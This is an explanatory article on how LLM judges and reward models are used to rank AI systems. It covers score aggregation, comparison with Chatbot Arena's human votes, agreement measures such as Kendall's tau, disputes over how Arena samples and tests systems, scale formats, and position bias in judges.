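# Using LLM judges and reward models to rank AI systems: from scores of single responses to a ranking

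## What does it mean to rank AI systems with a judge?

Ranking AI systems with a judge means having one AI model score the work of other systems, then ordering those systems by their scores. Chatbots, translation programs and similar systems produce free text, which has no answer key because two good replies to the same request may share hardly any words. People can judge each reply, but this is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers now use a model for much of the work. Han and Kim (2026) call such judges "a routine way to compare language systems" in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*.

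Two kinds of model serve as judges. A large language model (LLM), the type of model behind chatbots, needs only instructions to act as a judge. It is given a user's request and one or two responses, and told to grade or choose. A reward model is trained specifically to score responses. Its developers train it on pairs of responses labelled with the one people preferred, and it then takes a request and a response and outputs a single number. Developers mostly build reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that pushes a chatbot towards responses with high reward scores, and ranking systems is a secondary use. Reward models don't share a common scale, so a score of 0.3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same model. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), a large IBM Research study of judges, ran eight reward models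 over the same responses and found score ranges as narrow as −0.1 to 0.4 and as wide as −3000 to 5000.

A system is a model being tested, or a model being tested in a particular configuration. The same model can be both a system and a judge. In 2025, WMT, a yearly machine translation competition, included GPT-4.1 among its systems and also used it as a judge (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*).

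### The better response and the better system

A developer training a chatbot needs response-level judging, which means deciding which of two responses is better regardless of where they came from. Choosing between two chatbots requires system-level judging, which compares their overall quality, so no single response matters much.

Most tests of judges measure how well they judge individual responses. RewardBench, a well-known test from 2024, measures how often a judge picks the right response from a pair. Gera and colleagues point out that people who want a judge for ranking systems will probably choose one using such a test, because they have nothing better suited to their purpose. But a response-level test counts a judge's errors without taking into account which systems' responses were misjudged.

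A judge that makes fewer mistakes on individual responses can still rank systems less accurately. Suppose system A gives the better answer to 60 of 100 prompts and system B to the other 40. One judge gets 20 prompts wrong, 12 where A was better and 8 where B was. That gives A 48 + 8 = 56 wins, so A still ranks first. Another judge gets only 15 wrong, but A was better on all 15. That gives A 45 wins and B 55, so B ranks first. System bias is a judge's tendency to rate one system higher or lower than humans do, and a judge can have a lot of it while making few mistakes in total.

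### From prompts to a ranking

The notation of Gera and colleagues fits most versions of the procedure. There are $K$ prompts, $i_1, \dots, i_K$, and $L$ systems, $s_1, \dots, s_L$. Every system answers every prompt, giving $K \times L$ responses, where $r_k^l = s_l(i_k)$ is the response of system $l$ to prompt $k$. A judge $j_p$, where $p$ indexes the judges, then gives each prompt-response pair a numerical score, $\mathrm{Score}^p_{k,l}$.

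These numbers form the score matrix, a table with one row per prompt and one column per system. Here is a made-up example with four prompts, three systems and scores from 0 to 100.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Prompt 2 | 90 | 85 | 40 |
| Prompt 3 | 60 | 75 | 70 |
| Prompt 4 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| **Average** | **75** | **70** | **55** |

An aggregation rule $a$ reduces the matrix to a list of $L$ system scores, which Gera and colleagues write as $V^{p,a}$ because it depends on both the judge $p$ and the rule $a$. The table uses the plain average of each column. Other rules count how often a system outscores the rest, or fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the strengths of two systems to calculate the chance that one beats the other. Sorting the system scores gives the ranking, here A, B, C. The ranking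 doesn't show that A had the lowest score on the third prompt.

Some judges compare two responses instead of grading each one separately. Their judgments still fit in the matrix if they compare every system's responses with those of the same fixed system, called the anchor. Each cell then records which response the judge preferred and how strongly.

The last step is to check the result against a gold ranking, an order of the same systems that researchers treat as correct. The gold ranking usually comes from human votes. Gera and colleagues took theirs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two anonymous systems and vote for one.

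Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation are two common measures of how well two rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on the systems' places in the two rankings. Both range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. If human voters in the invented example preferred B to A and A to C, the rankings would agree on two of the three pairs, giving a tau of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and a Spearman correlation of 0.5.

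Producing the judge's ranking doesn't require the gold ranking, so a developer can rank a new system before it has any human votes. But this also means that people check the judge on one set of systems and use it on another. Han and Kim note that where there are no human labels at all, the only check left is a second judge.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the same procedure into four parts that a designer has to choose: the set of prompts, the judge model, the kind of verdict it gives, and the aggregation rule. The paper separates them because two popular benchmarks differed in both their prompts and their kind of verdict, so when one matched human rankings better, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

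*JuStRank* gives an idea of how large such an exercise can get. It used $K = 500$ prompts and $L = 63$ systems, which makes 31,500 responses for a judge to score. There were 48 judge set-ups. Eight were the reward models, which can do only one thing. The other forty came from ten LLMs, each of which did the job in four different ways:

- a grade from 0 to 100
- one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
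- a yes-or-no answer to whether the response is good, scored by the probability that the model puts on "yes"
- a comparison with an anchor's response

Altogether, this produced about 1.5 million scores in 48 matrices. The team could apply any of four aggregation rules to each matrix, so the same responses could lead to as many as 192 rankings.

### Where the practice came from

This procedure is older than chatbots, and an early version used a formula as the judge. Around 2000, human assessment of a translation program could take weeks or months, while its developers changed the program daily and wanted to know at once which changes helped. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed a formula for this in *BLEU* (2002). It counts how many of the words and short word sequences in a translation also occur in translations by professionals, and it lowers the score of translations that are too short.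 To test it, the team ranked five "systems" (three commercial programs and two human translators) on 500 sentences, then compared the ranking with ratings that twenty people had given to a sample of the same translations.

According to a footnote in the BLEU paper, BLEU has to match human judgment only on average over a test corpus, and its scores for single sentences will often differ from it. The paper's explanation is that BLEU treats all systems alike, so the errors cancel when one compares systems. Much of the later argument about judges is over whether they also treat all systems alike.

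Researchers later tested other automatic measures at the system level, in both summarization and translation. The translation field still distinguishes the system level from the level of single text segments, and *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports on the two separately.

BLEU needs a reference translation, but a request for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii has no comparable reference. Multiple-choice tests have right answers, but they missed what users liked about chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed to LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training that did respectably on such tests, although people often disliked its answers to open questions. Human votes would show which answers people prefer, but the paper called them "exceptionally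 slow and costly". The researchers therefore had GPT-4 grade the answers, and named the method "LLM-as-a-judge". Their question set, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing and coding, each with a follow-up. The Hawaii request is one of them, and its follow-up tells the system to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge could grade one answer, compare two, or grade with a reference solution at hand.

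Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* ranked systems by their win rate against a fixed opponent, the older OpenAI model Davinci003, with a judge such as GPT-4 comparing the responses. According to the project's description of *AlpacaEval*, a run should take less than five minutes, cost less than ten dollars and agree closely with human rankings.

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, to get harder prompts without paying experts to write them. They started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena and sorted them into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity and the need for problem-solving. They dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.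 A judge compares each system's answer to every prompt with GPT-4-0314's answer, once in each order, giving 1,000 verdicts per system. *JuStRank* later reused these 500 prompts and the stored responses to them.

Li and colleagues also compared what the benchmarks of the time demanded:

| | Who decides | Prompts per system | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | LLM judge | 160 (80 questions, two turns each) | 10 dollars |
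| AlpacaEval 2.0 | LLM judge | 800 | 10 dollars |
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 500 | 20 dollars |
| Chatbot Arena | human voters | more than 10,000 | "very high" |

### What depends on these rankings

Public leaderboards are the most visible use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that many people consult when a new model appears. Parts of it need no judge, because a program can check whether code works. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 15% of the index comes from AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 office tasks. Judges compare two systems' submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation, and also check single submissions against a list of criteria. One of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, decides each comparison. The comparison results go into an Elo rating, a scale from chess on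 which the gap between two players gives the expected result of a game. A separate leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, uses the same kind of comparison on tasks from 44 occupations. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on it with 1866 points, give or take 26.

Developers also routinely use rankings to make decisions the public doesn't see. While training a model, they save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and have to choose which one to continue with. Gao and colleagues describe this as an important use of automatic rankings, and Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard with it in mind, since human voting is too slow and expensive to repeat for every checkpoint. Checkpoints of one model also tend to be very similar, which makes them hard to rank.

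Many research papers also use a judge's verdict as the evidence that a new training method or architecture works. Gera and colleagues found this worrying, because the choice of judge, prompt and aggregation rule might be enough to reverse a paper's conclusion.

Translation researchers use automatic scores to choose which systems people will evaluate. For most language pairs at WMT25, two LLM judges and up to three models trained to imitate human ratings scored each system's output in segments of about 100 words. Kocmi and colleagues averaged the scores that each judge or model gave each system, then put these averages on a common scale. For each judge or model, they subtracted the median system score and divided by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile, so that a few very bad systems could not stretch the scale. They ranked the systems by the average of these rescaled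 scores.

Thirty-six teams had entered, too many for the human evaluation budget. Human evaluators typically received 18 systems per language pair. Eight were the best "constrained" systems, meaning small open models built from public resources, and the rest were the best of the remaining systems. For English into Egyptian Arabic, this excluded AyaExpanse-32B but included AyaExpanse-8B, which was smaller and scored lower but counted as constrained. For systems that the evaluators never saw, the automatic ranking is the official result. Some teams had used one of the competition's own judging methods as a reward model while building their systems.

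## What is the judge's ranking compared with, and how is agreement measured?

For chatbots, researchers have mostly taken the gold ranking from Chatbot Arena. The site began collecting votes in April 2023 as an academic project of the research group LMSYS. It has since become a company, which was called LMArena for a time and is now called Arena.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Visitors to the site can type any request. If they can't choose between the two anonymous answers, they can chat further or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site names the systems only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that don't count. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks for a comparison and not a grade because it is difficult to get a large crowd to apply one grading scale.

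Ranking by plain win rate would be unfair, because a system that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits a Bradley–Terry model. With $\theta_i$ for the strength of system $i$, its formula is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

The fitted strengths are those that make the recorded votes most probable. Two systems that were never compared directly can still be ranked together if a chain of shared opponents connects them. Until December 2023 the site used Elo ratings, which it updated after every vote, so the order of the votes affected the result. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that the new method gave "significantly more stable ratings". The published scores still follow the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one and a 17-point lead means a win rate of about 52%.

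Each score has a confidence interval, a range that reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of votes. Arena uses these intervals to give each system a "rank spread" as well as a single rank. A system's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of systems whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is 1 plus the number of other systems whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Suppose A scores 1500, B 1490 and C 1470, each give or take 8. The intervals of A (1492 to 1508) and B (1482 to 1498) overlap, so both have a rank spread of 1 to 2. C's interval (1462 to 1478) lies below both, so C is third. A study that uses only the single ranks as its gold ranking will count a judge as wrong for putting B above A, even though the order of A and B is uncertain.

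Arena also filters the votes and corrects for bias. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, thinning out repeated prompts removes around 10% of votes, and excluding conversations in which visitors tried to learn a system's name removes under 4%. Since September 2025 Arena has also dropped votes from people who seem to vote arbitrarily. In May 2026 it started to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. These votes favored the answer on the left and systems from the same developer as the earlier answers in the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model. LMArena uses similar terms to adjust for style, such as the length and formatting of answers.

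Arena's ranking became the usual gold standard for several reasons. By January 2024 it drew on about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, covering some 50 systems, including most well-known chatbots. Visitors write new prompts every day, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list of questions. The site also publishes part of its data, so others can recompute the ranking.

### What the votes measure

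A vote records which answer someone liked, and people can like an answer that is wrong. To find out how often this matters, Chiang and colleagues sampled battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. They gave the answers, without the models' names, to Berkeley graduate students, who spent three to five minutes on each battle and checked facts with a search engine. GPT-4 judged the same battles. The table shows how often each pair of raters agreed.

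| | Battles against Llama-2-13B | Battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitor and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Visitor and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

In most cases, visitors agreed with the experts slightly less often than the experts agreed with each other. The paper attributes most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. These mistakes didn't change which system came first, but they made the systems look closer than they were. GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of its battles with Llama-2-13B according to visitors, but 89.4% and 86.9% according to the two experts. So a judge isn't necessarily wrong if it reports wider gaps between systems than Arena's voters do.

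Even careful experts disagreed on 10% to 20% of battles, mainly because many prompts had no single right answer. Averaging more votes doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. If 60% of voters like short answers and 40% like thorough ones, the ranking will favour systems that give short answers however many people vote, and it will be wrong for the other 40%. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and they may want different things from, say, hospital staff.

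One person can also find two verdicts equally reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters have to choose just one. Some online comments are toxic on one reading and harmless on another. A human who sees both readings may choose "not toxic" and a judge "toxic", and the usual test counts this as a disagreement, although each would have accepted the other's answer. They recommend asking raters for every answer they find reasonable. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges by that standard but came seventh when raters had to choose one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first under forced choice, was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. This experiment ranked judges of single items and didn't use Arena's votes, but Arena's "tie" button is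 similarly ambiguous, since a tie can mean that two answers are equally good in every way or that each is better for a different purpose.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the votes. After a vote, a visitor can ask a follow-up question, and two newly drawn systems continue from the winning answer. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Gemini models did better in later rounds when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model.

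### Selective testing and unequal sampling

Some developers may also have had a better chance of scoring well than others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 systems and accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Arena let developers test unreleased variants under code names and publish only the score of the one they released. The team counted 27 such variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google.

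Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If a developer submits ten identical copies of a model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 15 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other systems ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine systems in between.

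The paper's other complaints are about data. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, whereas the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena had also effectively retired 205 systems but listed only 47 as retired. Fewer battles make a system's score less certain but don't lower it. The larger worry is that developers receive the prompts their systems answer and can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

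Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It shows the best systems more often to make the site better to use. It also pointed out that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge, so the training experiment doesn't show a gain with human voters. Arena put the benefit of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their figures were inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena said the size of the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.

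Arena correctly noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. New votes address the complaint by correcting a score that was high by luck, but they can't correct for a model that its developer has tuned to please Arena's voters. Meta's Llama 4 entry was one such model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Arena's statement that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer.

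Both sides have interests in this dispute. Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers. Since the dispute, Arena has begun to publish a list of retired systems, give more weight to battles involving rarely shown systems, and label a newly released system's score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and withdraw any of them without a published score, which is the practice Singh and colleagues most wanted to end. If a system's place in the gold ranking is too high for such reasons, a judge that places it correctly will appear to be biased against it.

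### How few votes decide the top places

The top of the ranking can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked systems, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order has changed.

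Removing just two of 57,477 Arena votes made two versions of GPT-4 trade first and second place. In those two votes, one of the versions had lost to the systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing 9 of 49,938 votes by an LLM judge also changed which system came first. The MT-Bench ranking was much more robust, since changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues think this may be due to its expert raters and carefully written questions. In basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes which team comes first.

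These are worst cases. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and the result mainly shows that the top two systems were nearly tied. Deliberate manipulation is a more practical danger, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks. Swapping the top two systems matters a lot to someone who wants to know which is best, but it hardly affects a judge's measured agreement with the whole ranking. A ranking of 59 systems contains 1,711 pairs, so reversing one pair changes Kendall's tau by about 0.001.

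### Different prompts for judges and voters

In *JuStRank*, the judges and the human voters saw different responses. The judges scored answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, while the gold ranking came from Arena's English "Hard Prompts" category, where visitors had voted on answers to their own questions. Gera and colleagues picked this category because its mix of requests resembles that of Arena-Hard. Their data and Arena's had 59 systems in common, and 968 of the 1,711 possible pairs of these systems had both judge scores and human head-to-head results.

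The judge and the voters saw different prompts, so when they order two systems differently, the judge may have made a mistake, or one system may be better at the Arena-Hard prompts and the other at the visitors' prompts. The gap between two systems can vary a lot by topic. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare an older GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on movie recommendations. So even a perfect judge might not reach a tau of 1 in *JuStRank*, and nobody knows how high it would get. There are also no human votes on the responses that the judges scored, so we can't tell from the gold data which individual scores were wrong.

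Having the judge and people rate the same responses, as the BLEU team did, avoids the problem. But this requires new human ratings, which are expensive, while Arena's votes already exist.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation

With $n$ systems there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the two rankings agree on $C$ of them and disagree on $D$, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Nine systems make 36 pairs. If the judge reverses two of them, Kendall's $\tau = (34 - 2)/36 = 0.889$. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, which is often easier to understand.

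| Reversed pairs out of 36 | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.889 | 94.4% |
| 6 | 0.667 | 83.3% |
| 15 | 0.167 | 58.3% |
| 18 | 0 | 50% |

With so few systems, a low positive tau means little. About three in ten random orderings of nine systems would reach 0.167 or more.

A pair of systems that the judge scores equally counts towards neither $C$ nor $D$, so it lowers tau half as much as a reversed pair does. A common variant, tau-b, shrinks the denominator to allow for ties. A judge that ties 4 of the 36 pairs and orders the other 32 correctly has a tau of 0.889 by the plain formula and a tau-b of 0.943. Studies don't always report which version they used.

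Spearman's correlation looks at how far each system is from its correct place. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s places in the two rankings, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one large error counts for more than several small ones. Consider two judges that each reverse 6 of the 36 pairs, so both have a tau of 0.667. The first judge puts the best system seventh and keeps the others in order. One system is then off by six places and six systems are off by one, so $\sum d_i^2 = 36 + 6 = 42$ and $\rho = 0.65$. The second judge reverses the order of the top three systems and of the next three. No system is off by more than two places, so $\sum d_i^2 = 16$ and $\rho = 0.867$. Spearman's correlation is therefore better for detecting a judge's strong bias against one system, while tau is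 easier to translate into the chance of choosing correctly between two systems. Spearman's correlation also tends to be higher than tau, so a Spearman's correlation of 0.9 in one paper isn't necessarily better than a tau of 0.8 in another.

Neither measure gives extra weight to the top places. Swapping first and second costs the same as swapping the two worst systems.

### Pairwise accuracy and soft pairwise accuracy

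Translation researchers often need to know only whether a new version of a system is better than the current one. In 2021 a Microsoft team led by Tom Kocmi proposed evaluating automatic scores by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs in which the same system gets the better automatic score and the better human rating. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals $(1 + \tau)/2$, so it carries the same information as tau. It is practical because pairs from different languages or test sets can be counted together, even if the scores aren't comparable between them.

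Like tau, pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie in the human ratings as a fact that the judge must reproduce. In 2024 Brian Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy to deal with this, and the WMT translation competition adopted it that year for comparing automatic scores at the system level. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, it uses a statistical test of whether $i$ is better than $j$, once with the human ratings and once with the automatic scores. The resulting p-values, $p^h_{ij}$ and $p^m_{ij}$, are near 0 if $i$ is clearly better, near 1 if $j$ is clearly better, and around 0.5 if the data can't tell. Soft pairwise accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between them:

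$$\mathrm{SPA} = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left| p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij} \right|.$$

Three invented pairs show how the two measures differ.

| Human p-value | Judge's p-value | Credit under pairwise accuracy | Credit under soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the first row, neither the humans nor the judge can separate the systems, so the judge loses little credit under the soft measure for favouring the opposite one. In the second row, the judge favours the right system but on almost no evidence, so it loses nearly half the credit. A drawback of the soft measure is that p-values depend on the amount of data as well as on quality. This matters little when humans and the judge rate the same translations, but it would matter more with Arena, where some pairs of systems have been compared thousands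 of times and others hardly at all.

### Why a wide spread of systems makes agreement look high

All these measures depend on which systems are in the test. For example, a judge might correctly rank three strong systems above three average ones, and those above three weak ones, but reverse the order within each group.

| | Places 1–3 | Places 4–6 | Places 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ranking | A B C | D E F | G H I |
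| Judge's ranking | C B A | F E D | I H G |

Of the 36 pairs, 27 consist of systems from different groups, and the judge gets all of them right. It gets the other 9 wrong, so tau is $(27 - 9)/36 = 0.5$, and Spearman's correlation is 0.8. A judge that ordered the systems within each group at random would average a tau of 0.75 and a Spearman correlation of 0.9. Neither judge is any use for choosing among A, B and C, even though these scores look good. If the test had included only those three systems, the first judge would have scored −1 on both measures.

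Adding more weak systems would raise the figures further even if the judge stayed the same. Soft pairwise accuracy has the same weakness, because easy pairs give p-values near 0 or 1 for both the human ratings and the judge's scores, and so get almost full credit. One remedy is to compute tau only on pairs of systems that people rate as close.

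## What kind of score should the judge give?

A judge can fill the score matrix with a reward model's numbers, ratings out of 100, verbal grades, probabilities of a "yes", or preferences between two responses. Some of these kinds of score produce more ties than others, and a tie doesn't show which system did better on that prompt.

### Five kinds of score

A reward model's scores have many decimal places, so two responses almost never tie. In *JuStRank*, every reward model's scores formed a single peak, which was symmetric for some models and close to one end of the range for others.

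The LLM judges produced the other four kinds of score. For the 0–100 rating, Gera and colleagues told the judges to reply with a number and no explanation. The judges often gave the same few numbers, so many responses tied. Ties were even more common with the verbal grades, which the team converted to numbers from 1 to 5.

The yes-or-no question uses the way an LLM writes. At each step the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. From the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the team calculated

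$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

A judge that puts a probability of 0.6 on "yes" and 0.2 on "no" gives a score of 0.75. But the judges were usually almost certain, so most scores were very close to 0 or 1. Two good responses might get 0.9991 and 0.9997, and the ranking then depends heavily on whether such a tiny gap counts as a win. With Mistral Large as the judge, averaging the scores gave a ranking with a tau of 0.73, but a Bradley–Terry model, which counts every gap as a full win, gave only 0.37.

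The judge compared each system's response with that of the anchor, GPT-4-0314, and chose one of five verdicts, which the team scored from −2 (the anchor's response is much better) to +2 (the system's is much better). The scores depend on how strong the anchor is and on which verdicts the judge tends to choose. Llama-3.1-8B called most responses about equal to the anchor's, while some other judges rarely chose "slightly better" or "slightly worse".

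### How fine a rating scale really is

A scale from 0 to 100 offers about twenty times as many values as a scale from 1 to 5, but judges don't use most of them. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 responses using several scoring formats. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 different values, and between 75% and almost 100% of its scores were multiples of five.

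Counting values still exaggerates how fine the scale is, since a judge may use some of them only once or twice. The team therefore calculated an effective number of levels. If $p_v$ is the share of responses that get the score $v$, this number is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_v p_v^2}.$$

The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen responses have the same score. If a judge gives 80 to half of all responses, 90 to 30% and 70 to 20%, the sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so its scale is equivalent to 1/0.38 = 2.6 equally used levels. The last column of the table shows how often two or more of the roughly four responses to a prompt shared the top score.

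| Format | Values offered | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The choice of agreement measure can hide these ties. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accept-or-reject verdicts had the highest tau-b of all the formats (0.55) but the lowest plain tau (0.22), because tau-b adjusts for ties. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4's scores for the same responses, not with human ratings.

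Ties are a bigger problem for picking the best response to one prompt than for picking the best system. Over 500 prompts, a slightly better system will get "Very Good" slightly more often, so its average can be higher even if most prompts end in a tie. This is probably why verbal grades can rank systems about as well as ratings out of 100.

Grading only works if the judge spreads its grades across the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes ratings that pile up near the top. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B rated the response that GPT-4 preferred above the other one in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises this to 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were tied. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 graded essays from the Thai bar exam. It could give half-points,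 but all 15 of its scores on one set of essays were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written reasons were coherent legal analysis, so the problem was in how it used the scale.

One remedy is to average all the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking only the most likely one. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses this average, called the expected score. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, while another has a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Calculating the expected score requires the judge's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

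### Does the range of the scale matter?

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the responses, instructions and judge the same and changed only the range of the scale. GPT-5-mini answered the prompts and then rated its own answers on thirteen scales. After conversion to a scale of 0 to 100, its average rating on Arena-Hard was 97.4 when it rated from 0 to 5, 93.3 from 0 to 100, and 88.3 from 0.3 to 0.7.

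Some odd ranges did much worse. Averaged over six benchmarks, 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points compared with the 0–5 scale when the scale ran from 6 to 7, but 82% did when it ran from 6.2 to 7.2. Two systems' scores therefore aren't comparable if they come from different scales. The study rated only one system's answers, so it doesn't show whether changing the scale for every system would change their ranking. A scale that lowered every system's average by four points wouldn't change the order. For ranking, the average of 97.4 is more worrying, because a better system could hardly score higher.

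In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six LLM judges rate the same 150 items. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if two raters give the same numbers. Between the average human and the average judge, it was 0.85 on a 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. These differences are small, and on the MT-Bench items the 0–10 scale did best. The measure also falls when a judge rates everything half a point too high, which wouldn't affect a ranking. Someone ranking systems therefore has little reason to prefer one ordinary scale to another, as long as the judge doesn't give nearly everything the same score.

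### Position bias

Judges that compare two responses often favor one because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test for this position bias is to judge the pair again with the order swapped and check whether the judge picks the same position both times.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to name a winner, GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position in both orders, and so a different summary each time, for 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%.

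Different judges favor different positions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second. Of the 908 comparisons in which order affected its verdict, it chose the summary shown second both times in 794 and the one shown first both times in one.

Stronger models tend to have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far the first position's share of wins was from 50% on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a gap near zero may still be affected by order, since it may favor the first position on some prompts and the second on others.

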